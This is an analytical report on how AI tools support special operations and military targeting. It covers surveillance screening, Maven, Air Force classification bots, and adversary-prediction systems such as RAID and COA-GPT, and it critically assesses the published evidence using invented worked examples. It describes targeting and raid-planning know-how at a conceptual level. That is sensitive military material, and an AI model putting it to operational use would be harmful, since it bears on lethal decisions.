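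Lt. Gen. Lawrence Ferguson, who heads Army Special Operations Command, emphasised the benefit of less manual sorting at the Senate hearing. He said he first wanted to use AI on the battlefield to screen surveillance data, which would reduce the mental load on the people who process it. At the time, his command's biggest use of AI was predicting when helicopters would need maintenance. A team that has been awake all night would gain a lot if software reduced six hours of video to ten clips, but it would miss anything the software wrongly discarded, because nobody would have time to watch the rest. A US Central Command spokesman told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that during the Iran war the command used AI to screen data initially and left verification to human analysts. A twelve-person team has few people to spare for verification.

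Translation software could let a team question a villager or follow an intercepted radio call without bringing an interpreter or reaching one by satellite. The device would have to recognise the speech, translate it and read out the result, and mistakes at each stage would carry into the next. Missing one short word could turn "he is not here" into "he is here", and a team with nobody who spoke the language might not notice. None of the four commanders who described their uses of AI to the Senate mentioned translation.

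Classification often slows sharing with partners. Huntley's Marines are trying to put data from American top secret systems and partners' sensors on one screen, and to pass the result to the Pacific theatre's network for coordinating strikes. "We are not there yet," he told the senators. Local processing could help in simple cases. A team working beside Philippine troops could give them a map location from its own drone without first sending anything to Hawaii. If the location also drew on a secret source, the team would need a way to decide whether its partners could see it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes one solution, a targeting system that shows users only what their role or clearance allows. This helped NATO members take part in an American exercise in 2023.

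### Top secret to secret in seconds

Air Force special operations troops used AI "bots" to share threat warnings faster in the Iran war. On the war's first day, a small team at their command realised that MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft were in danger. Top secret national intelligence could warn their crews, but people needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a cockpit or a drone's ground control station. The bots delivered a secret-level version two to three seconds after detection, Lt. Gen. Michael Conley told senators. A drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, so it could have flown into danger before the older process delivered a warning.

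Conley's times are an official's statement, not a published measurement, but the difference is so large that moderate errors would hardly matter. His claim about results is harder to assess. He said the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days and that his command had data to show it, but he gave no number. Military Times' *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (2026), which covered the hearing, put reported Reaper losses at about 24, though the tool could still have saved others. To estimate how many, an outsider would need to know how often crews changed course after a warning and how many of those aircraft Iran would otherwise have hit. Conley also gave no rate for errors, such as releasing a detail that should have stayed top secret.

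This case provides little evidence about local processing because the software carried national intelligence to aircrews over working links, whereas a team on the ground might have no link. The Pentagon is interested in using such software more widely, and the Association of Defense Communities' *Push For AI in Battle Met with Calls for Caution* (2026) notes a pilot programme in which another Air Force system will classify sensitive military information.

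Conley also gave two different accounts of software that helps analysts process drone video. He told the senators that it spread information among intelligence staff in seconds instead of hours, but in his written statement he wrote that it had cut the time from detection to engagement "from hours to seconds". Engagement includes the decision to attack, which took eight minutes in the invented example. If the whole interval lasted seconds, a person could have done little more than approve what was on the screen, unless a commander had made most of the decision beforehand. The spoken version is easier to believe, but Conley published no measurements for either.

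### The rescue of an F-15 crew

Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that Adm. Bradley told a symposium in Honolulu that AI was speeding up intelligence work and so enabling missions that would have been impossible years ago. His example was the rescue of a downed pilot, one of two crew members who landed miles apart after Iran shot down their American F-15E on 3 April 2026. But in the remarks about the rescue that the article quotes, he credited synchronised intelligence, cyber support and "disciplined coordination across multiple elements", and mentioned neither AI nor computers in the field.

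Other accounts describe a very large operation with much central direction. Altman and Newdick recount that rescuers reached the pilot within hours, but the weapon systems officer hid in the mountains for about 50 hours. American officials fixed his location from a beacon about 14 hours after the aircraft was hit, and the CIA helped to find him. President Trump said the mission to fetch him involved 155 aircraft. AFP's *'Incredibly dangerous'* (2026) gives Trump's totals for both rescues as more than 170 aircraft and some 200 troops. AI may have helped in the intelligence effort, but the rescue is not evidence for software that a team carries.

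The rescue is better evidence for what distant staff can add. By Trump's account, people watching the mountain from 40 miles away saw something move, then saw no movement for 45 minutes. They thought they were probably wrong but kept the camera on it, and eventually the man stood up. The officer also sent a four-digit number, which puzzled officials until they recognised it as a police code for an officer in distress. They confirmed his identity by asking a question about his father that only he could answer. A faster detector probably wouldn't have helped them interpret the code or confirm who he was.

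### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The Georgetown study mentioned earlier, of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, comes closest to a measurement. The corps, which deploys quickly in a crisis, used the Maven Smart System, an outgrowth of Project Maven, to choose targets for artillery and other weapons. It developed its version of the system through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began in 2020 with a tabletop exercise, according to the Department of War. Later exercises ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

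Probasco reports in the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) study that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of its counterpart of more than 2,000 staff in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American war in Iraq that began in 2003. The Maven software highlights satellite images for analysts to review, sends each proposed target electronically to the person who must approve it and then to a firing unit, and returns the case to analysts to assess the damage. Without Maven, staff do much of this by hand. An officer told C4ISRNET in 2024 that one pass through these steps with Maven could take less than a minute.

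The staffing comparison has serious limits. Probasco set out to explain how the Army built the system, and she doesn't publish the measure on which the two cells were equal. Her team relied on interviews with unnamed people and attended one development exercise. The corps was shooting at practice targets, while the earlier cell was fighting a war. The cell of 20 also had a lot of help, because at least 21 companies contributed to the software and some of their engineers worked alongside the soldiers. The corps' deputy commander, Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

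When soldiers in the corps noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with its developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. A twelve-person team on a hillside could also switch off a failing detector, but would have nobody nearby to repair it and few people to take over its work.

Army leaders hope the system will eventually support 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared these equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to reject a duplicate target, but it's very little time to work out who is inside a house.

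Probasco's study is moderate evidence that software can reduce the staff a large headquarters needs during an exercise. Conley's and Bradley's statements are weaker evidence of benefit because neither included data that others could check. None of these sources reports a controlled test with special operations teams, although one may exist in other public sources or in classified files. Such a test would have similar teams assess the same compound, some with local software and some without, and record how often they chose correctly and how quickly.

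### Who sees the results and who decides

Local processing also changes who sees a result first. Under the older arrangement, an analyst watched the video, threw out obvious mistakes and sent the team a conclusion. A tablet can show the team every detection, including mistakes, as the model makes it. An unnamed intelligence official told Defense One that operators now receive imagery that only specialists saw about ten years ago, combined with many other sources and updated every 15 minutes.

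Large headquarters have made a similar change. In the 18th Airborne Corps, the whole staff can see the software's detections in satellite images in real time, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. But that staff includes imagery analysts who can tell their colleagues when a "launcher" is really a fuel lorry, while the team on the hillside would have to work this out for itself.

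Local processing can also shift authority from commanders to team leaders. A team leader who has the evidence on his tablet but no link to his commander must decide alone or wait. Even when the link works, a commander who has only a summary may find it hard to overrule someone who has watched the video. Commanders can still keep the decision, though. Deffenbaugh's plan was to combine data at the edge so that a decision-maker could authorise action, which could leave the authority with a distant commander. A command could also let a team leader use the software's output to move or hide, but require outside approval for a raid.

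Control of the software's settings is another form of authority. If the team leader lowers the confidence needed for an alert, the tablet will miss fewer people but produce more false alarms (warnings of hostile intent or presence where there is none). Probasco's centre, CSET, recommends that commanders decide in what circumstances their troops may use a decision aid, and prepare those troops to adjust its settings as conditions and risks change. Ferguson wanted to go further, telling the senators that operators needed the authority to "tinker" with failing systems, especially drones, whose proprietary software makes operators depend on the manufacturer for repairs.

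### The distant second reader

When a team sends its video to headquarters, someone outside the team looks at it before the team acts. Local processing makes this review optional, and people will be tempted to skip it when time is short. Conley's classification software made a similar change, leaving humans to supervise a process they used to carry out. Human review could also disappear at headquarters. Some military officials claim to have produced intelligence reports that "no human hands" touched, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026).

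A team can make a better decision without relying on a distant analyst. After watching the compound all night, it may know that the gate sticks, that the dog barks at everyone, and that the man with the long object carried it to the fields at dusk. An analyst may see only a few seconds of compressed overhead video, between clips from three other places. Analysts also make mistakes, and even a correct answer is useless if it arrives after the bomb maker has left. CSET similarly argues that, because records of combat are scarce, traditional intelligence work that draws on a richer understanding of the context can be more valuable than an AI system's analysis.

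Some of the context an operator needs is at headquarters. An analyst there may know that a suspect came off the watchlist on Tuesday, or that another unit's informant lives in the target house. The analyst has probably slept, is in no danger, and has not spent the night preparing for a raid that new information could cancel. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that human analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. That is harder for a tired person under pressure, who may rely on the software too much.

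The second reader could catch mistakes that the team leader misses. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software labels 100 farm tools as rifles and the leader catches 80 of the mistakes. If an analyst then catches 80 per cent of the rest, four get through instead of 20. This assumes that the two people make their mistakes independently. If they look at the same blurred picture, they may both mistake the same 20 tools for rifles.

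The second reader is therefore most valuable when he has information that the team lacks. Consulting him need not take an extra 26 minutes, because even the slow link in the earlier example can send one small picture in less than a second. A team with a few minutes of satellite time could send the one picture the raid depends on, ask whether the man is holding a rifle, and keep watching while it waits. If the team had no link, the leader could show the picture to a teammate without revealing the software's label. The teammate would be just as tired, but he would at least form his own opinion first.

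A headquarters can answer such questions only if it still employs people who know the area. CSET warns organisations against hasty or under-resourced decisions based on a false idea of what AI can do. If a command cut its analysts because of the comparison between 20 people and 2,000, a team could send back a picture that nobody at headquarters was qualified to examine.

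## How software predicts an adversary's next actions

### Four different estimates

Predicting an adversary can mean estimating where he is, what he can do, what he will probably do next or what he wants. These estimates need different data, and a tool can be good at one and poor at another. Anyone offered a system that "predicts enemy intent" needs to know which of these estimates its makers tested.

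The team on the hillside might want all four. The software must recognise people and have the camera's direction to report that two men are at the gate. To report that they can stop a raid, it must also assume that the long object beside them is a rifle, that they have ammunition and that they know how to shoot. Predicting that they will shoot requires some model of how they decide, based on factors such as their habits, their orders or what they have noticed on the hillside. Inferring what they want requires choosing between goals, since a man who drives off before dawn may be moving the bomb maker or fetching a vet.

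The estimates also get harder to check. The team can confirm a location by looking again and a forecast by waiting, but it may never learn why the man drove away. Developers therefore have few confirmed examples of intent for training or testing software.

The order of these estimates varies between tools. Some software could predict that the men will change places at 02:00 because they have done so every night, without estimating their goal. Other tools estimate the goal first and work out the action from it, so a wrong goal leads to a wrong forecast.

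*Knowledge Acquisition for Adversary Course of Action Prediction Models* (Brown, Santos and Bell, 2002) defines a commander's intent as the end state he wants, why he wants it, how he plans to reach it and how committed he is. By this definition, "the guards intend to fight" describes only part of their intent. They might fight for thirty seconds so that someone can escape, or until they are dead, and a raiding force would plan differently for each.

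Military staffs usually express forecasts as enemy courses of action, or candidate plans, and distinguish the most likely from the most dangerous. Kott and Ownby (2015) argue in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* that planning only for the most dangerous one is not enough, because culture, training and psychology may lead an enemy to choose another.

### Bayes' rule for plans

Plan recognition works backwards from behaviour to the plan that might have produced it. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

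P(plan | observations) ∝ P(plan) × P(observations | plan)

P(plan), the prior, is the probability of a plan before the team has observed anything. P(observations | plan), the likelihood, is the probability of the team's observations if the adversary is following that plan. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The software multiplies the two numbers for each plan and scales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

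Suppose the team sees two men taking turns at the gate all night, and at 03:00 someone starts a car in the yard and leaves the engine running. The software has three explanations to choose from. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of men taking turns | Chance of engine running | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, with the bomb maker staying | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 20% |
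| Guards, about to move the bomb maker | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.036 | 60% |
| A family with a sick animal | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 20% |

Before the car started, the probability that the bomb maker was staying was 57 per cent, and the probability of a move was 14 per cent. After the car started, the probability of staying fell to 20 per cent and the probability of a move rose to 60 per cent.

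The team can now forecast an action without deciding which goal is behind it. Suppose the car would leave before dawn in 5 per cent of cases if the bomb maker is staying, 90 per cent if the guards are moving him and 30 per cent if a family needs a vet. Weighting these chances by the results in the table gives a 61 per cent chance that the car leaves, but the team still won't know who will be in it.

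The result depends heavily on the prior. If the informant has been wrong before, the team might start with a 90 per cent chance that this is an ordinary family and divide the rest between the other two explanations in the same ratio. The same observations then give a 60 per cent chance of a family and a 30 per cent chance of a move. The prior is easy to get wrong because people often neglect how rare a condition is when they judge such evidence.

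Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the two observations are independent under any one explanation. In the family's case they probably are not, because a sick animal would both keep the men awake and make them need the car. If the chance of seeing both were 8 per cent instead of the 2 per cent in the table, a family would become the most probable explanation, at 50 per cent.

The software also assigns all of its probability to the explanations on its list. The list does not include a landowner who has hired two men because of thefts, so that explanation gets no probability, however well it fits the evidence.

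Brown and his colleagues planned a much larger version for the US Air Force. One network of probabilities would link an adversary's beliefs about himself and about American forces to his goals, and another would link the goals to actions that sensors or informants could observe. The team had previously worked on software that infers what a computer user wants from keystrokes and mouse movements, which are complete and exact, while reports about an enemy are incomplete and inexact. The probabilities would come mainly from human experts, and the team acknowledged that many of the analysts' rules are hard to extract because analysts refine them over years of practice. The paper describes a plan for a prototype and contains no test results.

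As part of that plan, their partners at Lockheed Martin were developing software to look first for the evidence that would best separate the competing explanations. This could be valuable even if the probabilities were rough. The hillside team, for example, might point the drone at the animal shed. A man would be likely to carry water there at 03:30 if an animal were sick, but unlikely to if he were a guard, so the team could learn more from one look at the shed than from another hour of watching the gate.

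### Searching moves and countermoves

Game-theoretic software assumes that the adversary is also choosing his best move. Given the moves open to each side, the likely result of each combination and each side's goals, it recommends a move and predicts the adversary's reply.

Suppose the bomb maker will run as soon as the raid begins, and the team has enough people to cover only one side of the compound. The table shows the chance of catching him, using invented numbers.

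| | He runs east | He runs west |
|---|---|---|
| Team covers the east | 90% | 40% |
| Team covers the west | 20% | 70% |

If the team always covered the east, a man who knew this would run west. In the solution, the team covers each side half the time and the man runs west 70 per cent of the time. The team then catches him 55 per cent of the time, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

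The 70 per cent figure applies to a capable fugitive who knows both routes and wants only to escape. The real man may panic and run to his car at the east gate, where a team covering the east would catch him 90 per cent of the time. He may also stay to defend his family, which would make the whole table wrong. In this method, a person supplies the adversary's goal at the start, and the software does not discover it.

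A real fight has too many possible combinations of actions for software to examine them all, so programs look at a sample. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the size of the sample matters. It used 50 invented scenarios, including urban operations and humanitarian evacuations, each with a fixed friendly plan. The friendly side won 92 per cent of the simulated fights when the enemy drew one reply at random, and 82 per cent when the enemy drew eight replies and used the best. A plan may therefore look safe only because the software has tried too few enemy replies.

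In that experiment, the "best" plan was the one with the highest score, calculated as 0.5 times its effectiveness minus 0.3 times its cost and 0.2 times its risk. An enemy who did not mind losing men would use different weights and might choose a different reply. Most of the researchers work for a company, Anote AI. Their test programs chose plans by random sampling, and the researchers did not test a language model or use real data.

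They also found that a setting meant to change how a scenario was framed had no effect, because the program stored it but never used it. An early test of whether framing mattered had therefore shown a change of exactly zero, which a buyer could easily have taken as proof that the software was robust.

### Learning from past behaviour

A model trained on past behaviour uses records of earlier situations and what happened next to estimate the probability of each possible next move. It does not need a theory of what the adversary wants. If guards at one compound had changed shift at about 02:00 on 27 of 30 nights, a simple model would put the chance of a change at that time tonight at about 90 per cent.

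The hillside team has watched for one night, not 30, so developers would have to train its model on other compounds, perhaps in another country, where the guards may have had different habits. Kott and Ownby list generalisation as one of the main difficulties with pattern recognition, especially in complicated terrain. They also warn that an enemy who knows about the method could use it to deceive.

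Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, argues more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that predictions built on experience cannot anticipate when an adversary will act unconventionally. His examples are Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance to the Russian invasion in February 2022. The objection is strongest for rare, large decisions like these. It is weaker for a guards' shift change, which an adversary may have good reasons to repeat in the same way every night, though guards may change their routine if they suspect someone is watching.

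Language models learn from a wide range of text instead of records of one adversary. A user gives the model a description of the situation, perhaps with a map and extracts from military doctrine, and it drafts enemy courses of action in plain prose. This could help supply explanations missing from a calculation that uses Bayes' rule, since a model might suggest the landowner and his thieves to a team leader who had been awake all night. Assigning probabilities to its suggestions is harder, partly because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again.

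*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists simulating an adversary's reactions among the models' possible uses. The list came from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, so it is poor evidence that the idea works. The paper also repeats earlier researchers' warnings about language models' poor reasoning, overconfidence and tendency to escalate conflicts disproportionately.

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) makes a much bolder claim, reporting 73 per cent accuracy on geopolitical predictions a year ahead. The researchers also tested their models on 127 strategic decisions made between 1945 and 2020. But their training data covered campaigns from 1900 to 2026, so unless they removed those cases, a model could have learned how the decisions turned out. The 73 per cent is the developers' own figure, and its value depends on how easy the events were to predict.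 Even if it holds up, it doesn't measure how well software can predict what two guards will do over an hour, because it concerns the behaviour of states over a year.

### CADET's apparent foresight

The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) shows how easily planning software can seem to predict an enemy. This forerunner of later American work on the problem planned ground operations for Army brigades, which have several thousand soldiers. A planner entered a sketch and two to 20 broad tasks, and CADET expanded them into a detailed schedule of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

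CADET used rules to look up a likely enemy reaction to each friendly action, and then a friendly response to that reaction. For example, when one unit moves forward through another's positions, both are exposed to artillery. CADET searched for enemy guns within range, added an enemy bombardment to the plan and scheduled a friendly response.

Nine officers, ranked from major to colonel, graded plans for five scenarios without knowing whether CADET or Army officers had written them. A grade of 5 out of 10 meant the plan was typical of current practice. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the Army officers' plans 4.4, a small difference given that individual grades had a standard deviation of about 2. A planner using CADET spent about 0.4 hours on each plan, one-fortieth of the 16 person-hours a human staff needed.

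CADET did not look ahead, but worked backwards from key events that a human had already put in the sketch. Its plans still seemed to anticipate the enemy's actions several moves ahead, and the judges never felt that it had neglected the enemy. Kott and Ownby call this foresight "largely an illusion". Expert readers could judge whether a written plan looked sensible, but testing whether the software could predict an opponent requires one who is free to act differently than predicted.

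### RAID against a human enemy

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, arranged such a test in its Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making programme (RAID), which ran from 2004 to 2008. Kott worked on it at DARPA and Ownby at a contractor. RAID dealt with urban fighting between infantry and insurgents, at battalion level or below. The missions included capturing an insurgent leader and rescuing hostages, which makes RAID unusually relevant to special operations.

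*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two main modules. One of them, the adversarial reasoning module, predicted what each enemy team would do. One part of this module used a Bayesian network to estimate the team's emotions and goals from its behaviour, then ran simulated "ghost" versions of the team forward in time. The other part searched moves and countermoves to predict where enemy teams would go and to recommend friendly moves against them.

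The deception reasoning module searched for feints, decoys and hidden forces. Among other things, it compared what the enemy would give up to carry out a deception with what he would gain if the friendly commander believed it.

In 2005, during Phase I, the researchers tested RAID in an Army combat simulation. The friendly side had five armoured vehicles and 18 teams of four soldiers, and the enemy had 20 teams of three with assault rifles and rocket-propelled grenades. Each game covered a square kilometre of city and lasted about two hours. The battle stopped every 15 minutes so that the commander could receive new forecasts, which covered up to the next 30 minutes. RAID took two minutes on average to produce a forecast, and five at most.

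A red team of five experienced wargamers played the insurgents and could move their forces anywhere and use any tactics. The friendly commander had RAID in one game of each pair and a staff of two intelligence experts and two operations experts in the other. The same commander played the same mission from the same starting positions both times, several days apart, and the researchers varied whether he used RAID or the staff first. They did not tell the red team which one it was facing, and the red team said afterwards that it could not tell.

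These were strong precautions, but the games were very artificial in one respect, because both sides knew the position, strength and movement of every unit on the map. RAID therefore did not have to find enemy units, and feints were the only kind of deception its deception module could look for.

The commander with RAID scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs. If RAID and the staff were equally good, the commander with RAID would still score higher in at least 11 pairs about 24% of the time by chance, so the win count alone does not show that RAID was better.

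The scores support a similar conclusion. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, RAID games averaged 75.5 points and staff games 72.3, with a standard deviation of 10. Scores rose with progress towards the objective and enemy losses, and fell with friendly and civilian casualties. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81 per cent, well below the 95 per cent that researchers usually want. If the standard deviation refers to the differences between paired games, the result is compatible with anything from a staff lead of about four points to a RAID lead of about 11. The scores fit their main claim, that RAID was as effective as the staff, but are too few to rule out a modest gap in either direction.

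RAID's average error in predicting where enemy teams would be was half the staff's. In some games, RAID predicted the movements of 19 of the 20 teams to within one building. For example, a team might pass on one side of a house when RAID had expected it on the other.

The evidence on intentions and deception is thinner. The researchers told some red players to act out emotions, such as low morale. RAID and the staff generally identified the same teams, but RAID did so 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one game it labelled a team on the commander's flank "cowardly", and he kept advancing without reinforcing that side; the team never attacked. However, frightened people in a real battle may behave less consistently than players acting out assigned emotions. RAID also recognised only four of the red team's nine feints, even though it could see every enemy unit. The staff recognised three, and Ownby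 and Kott accept that the difference is not statistically significant.

The game scores also reflected more than RAID's predictions. Commanders with RAID had to follow its general recommendations for their own forces, and some said its advice on timing had helped them. A good score could therefore come from a good plan for those forces as well as from a correct forecast. The rule also prevented commanders from rejecting bad advice, which they might do in a real operation.

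### When most of the enemy was hidden

In later RAID games, the two sides no longer had complete information. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) reports that each side began with information about only 20 to 25 per cent of the other's force. The friendly side then received reports of what its simulated soldiers and sensors could realistically detect, such as machine-gun fire from a window, and some of these reports were wrong. RAID and the four-person staff had to estimate from the same reports where the remaining enemy teams were.

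To measure the error, the researchers drew a circle around each estimated position and enlarged all the circles together until they contained half of the enemy's actual positions. A smaller radius meant a better estimate. Sixty per cent of RAID's estimates had a radius of 76 metres or less, while the same share of the staff's had a radius of 115 metres or less. About 34 per cent of RAID's estimates and 10 per cent of the staff's had a radius within 50 metres.

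This is RAID's most impressive result, because the enemy was hiding and the staff were competent soldiers. But it covers only the first of the four estimates, where the enemy was at that moment. Kott and Milks leave out the module that predicted future actions, so their figures don't show how accurate RAID's forecasts were when most of the enemy was out of sight.

The measure also has weaknesses. It ignores the half of the enemy force that the estimates located worst, and those fighters might be the ones waiting in ambush. Extra guesses can shrink the radius but never enlarge it, so unless the researchers limited the number of guesses, they did not penalise RAID for showing fighters who weren't there. The researchers recorded RAID's estimates for every minute of the game, while the staff produced new ones for the record about every 15 minutes, so some of the staff's error may come from outdated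 estimates.

The staff may also have been easy to beat. *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) reports that staff members in the programme often applied a pattern they had learned and then discounted evidence against it. A red team that kept changing its tactics could lead them into large errors. RAID had no experience or intuition, but it kept track of every team. Matching the human staff was a useful achievement, but it does not show that either RAID or the staff was accurate enough to justify a raid.

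The Army later tried RAID in exercises with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. A company commander used it in his command vehicle, where it read reports from the Army's battle command network and suggested likely ambushes, hidden positions and escape routes. Kott and Milks say the Army was adopting the tool but give no accuracy figures from these trials.

A twelve-person team would have found RAID difficult to use because it needed detailed three-dimensional maps with doors, windows and floors, and a steady supply of computer-readable positions. The Phase I version could not use spoken or written reports, or raw sensor data. The detection and fusion software that teams are now getting could supply some of this data, but it could also introduce errors.

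### Planning with language models

Much of the newer research uses language models to write plans for friendly forces and predicts the enemy's actions little or not at all. The best documented example is COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built at the Army Research Laboratory. A commander describes the mission and terrain, and the software adds extracts from Army doctrine. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then drafts a plan with an order for every friendly unit. A draft takes seconds, and the commander can ask for changes in ordinary language.

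COA-GPT received the exact position and type of every enemy unit and didn't have to predict what the units would do. The researchers tested its plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. The game's standard AI sent enemy ground units to fixed positions by the river crossings, where they fired on anyone who came within range. One enemy aviation unit flew the same patrol route throughout.

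The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert. It beat programs that had trained on the scenario for as many as 112,000 simulated battles, but it lost more friendly units than those programs or the human. The researchers suggest that this was because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, while the others could adjust their orders during the fight. The scoring deducted ten points for losing a unit and added ten for destroying an enemy unit, an exchange that a special operations team would rarely accept.

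The highest scores came after COA-GPT received two prepared instructions as human feedback. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's single one, and the second specified how to divide the ground force and attack the enemy's artillery. Some of the tactics therefore came from the people who wrote the instructions. These games tested prediction much less well than RAID's, in which people played the enemy and could change their minds. Goecks and Waytowich left modelling enemy commanders' intentions to future work.

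Later systems divide the work among several language-model agents. *IFPV* (2026) describes one that turns a commander's intent into a sequence of actions and checks the plan with a separate module. The system improved mission success by 19.4 per cent over a single-step language model and cut the average cost of an operation by 41.7 per cent. These results suggest that dividing the task helps a language model to plan, but they don't show how the system would compare with a human staff or whether it could predict a human enemy.

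Researchers have also put language models into simulated military crises. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites work in which recent models generated strategic responses and judged how a conflict might escalate, and it forecasts a larger role for them in wargames. A model that can play a convincing adversary can't necessarily predict what a particular one, such as the guard at the east gate, will do, but it may still be useful in rehearsal. The team leader could ask a model to argue the guards' side and list ten ways they might respond to a helicopter, then check whether his plan covers each one.

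### DARPA's newer programmes

DARPA has returned to the problem several times since RAID. Defense News' *DARPA to use artificial intelligence to help commanders in ‘gray zone’ conflicts* (2018) described COMPASS, a programme for conflicts below the level of conventional war. Its software was meant to infer an adversary's intentions by measuring how he responded to a stimulus. The hillside team could try something similar by flying its drone low enough for the men at the gate to hear. Trained guards might wake the others and take up positions, while a farmer might look up and go back to his animal. The drawback is that guards would then know someone was watching them.

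In February 2025 the agency asked industry for proposals for Kallisti, a 30-month programme to develop what it called an "algorithmic theory of mind". The software would model how an adversary sees a situation, which risks and rewards matter to him and how he expects events to develop. Kallisti comes closest to estimating what an adversary wants. But according to *Wanted* (Keller, 2025), the software is meant for national security officials who need to deter or persuade an adversary, and they would normally have far more time and background information than a team before a raid.

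The latest programme returns to friendly tactics. DARPA's *DISCORD* (2026) describes a "tactics engine" that would combine live sensor data with detailed simulation and keep generating new options as conditions changed. It would give commanders several different strategies instead of one best answer, partly so that adversaries could not predict their choice. DARPA requested proposals in May 2026, with a deadline of 9 July, so there has been little time for results.

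DISCORD belongs to Ender's Foundry, a Department of War project to speed up AI-enabled simulation. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* lists faster development of such simulation among the aims of the department's January 2026 AI strategy. A copy of the DISCORD request on the contracting site FedOps mentions game theory, theories of behaviour and edge computing, so some of the technology could eventually run near a field team. DISCORD would need some model of the enemy in its simulation, because tactics that work only against a passive opponent would be of little use.

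Other tools are for headquarters. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Thunderforge, a prototype from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, uses AI to help staffs with operational and strategic planning. Those staffs spend hundreds of hours collecting data from incompatible computer systems, so such a tool could save them a great deal of work even without predicting an enemy's actions.

### No test against a real adversary

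None of the published tests of CADET, RAID or COA-GPT compared the software's forecasts with what a real adversary did. Officers graded CADET's plans, wargamers played against RAID, and COA-GPT's enemy came from a computer game. RAID's trials at Fort Monmouth used real soldiers, but only in an exercise. The strategic language models' year-ahead predictions do concern real events, but on a quite different scale. Classified tests may exist, and the lack of public evidence does not prove that the methods fail.

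Kott and Milks wanted to test RAID on real operations but found very few in which anyone knew the enemy's actual situation in enough detail. They also considered exercises with live forces, but introducing new technology into these was expensive and events were hard to control. They settled for comparing RAID with human experts in a simulation. This was a reasonable way to judge the software against the staff it might assist, but it could not show how often either would be right about a real enemy.

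Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to check. If the software warns of an ambush and the team takes another road, nobody finds out whether the ambush was there. Reconnaissance missions mostly avoid this problem because the team watches for hours or days without intervening. During such missions, the software could record its forecasts without showing them to the team, and the command could later compare them with what the people being watched did.

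## Why predictions of intent fail without any deception

Software can misjudge people's intentions even when nobody is trying to fool it. The simplest cause is that hostile people are rare in most places, so even a good detector may flag more harmless people than hostile ones.

### One hostile person in a hundred

Suppose 10,000 people pass through a market while a team watches, and 100 of them intend to attack. The team's software flags 90 per cent of the attackers and 5 per cent of everyone else. That is 90 attackers and 495 other people, so only about 15 per cent of the people flagged intend to attack.

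Even if the system caught every attacker, only 17 per cent of the people it flagged would be hostile. Reducing false alarms helps more, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent before half of the flagged people were hostile.

The result also depends on the base rate, which is how common a condition such as hostile intent is among the people the software judges. At a compound where 30 per cent of the adults are hostile, 89 per cent of the people the same software flagged would be hostile. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless people, the figure would be 95 per cent. A developer could honestly report the laboratory figure, but it would badly mislead a team that relied on it in the market.

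### When the second cue repeats the first

A team might try to solve the problem by waiting for a second cue. The table shows the results for the people in the market if the software flags only those who show both cues. In the independent case, the second cue has the same error rates as the first. In the partly overlapping case, it appears in 95 per cent of the attackers who showed the first cue and in half of the harmless people who did.

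| Evidence | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cue only | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Second cue, independent | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Second cue, partly overlapping | 86 | 248 | 26% |
| Second cue repeats the first | 90 | 495 | 15% |

A second cue may only repeat the first, as when two informants heard the same rumour from the same cousin. Software that treats their reports as independent will display a 77 per cent probability of hostile intent when the true figure is still 15 per cent. To correct this, developers need to know how often the cues occur together among harmless people, and few will have that data for a particular market.

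### Ordinary acts that look like preparation

A cue is useful only if hostile people show it more often than harmless people do. Suppose the software has already flagged a man who has a 15 per cent chance of being hostile, and he then loads large containers into a car. If 80 per cent of attackers and 40 per cent of ordinary residents do this, the chance that he is hostile rises to 26 per cent. If the analyst or developer assumes that only 2 per cent of residents do it, they will put the chance at 88 per cent.

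In a district where the taps often run dry, 40 per cent may be closer to the truth. Someone who has never lived there might not think of water at all. Local customs such as carrying water, sleeping on the roof in summer or taking a rifle to guard sheep can look like threats to an observer who sees them accurately but underestimates how many harmless people do the same.

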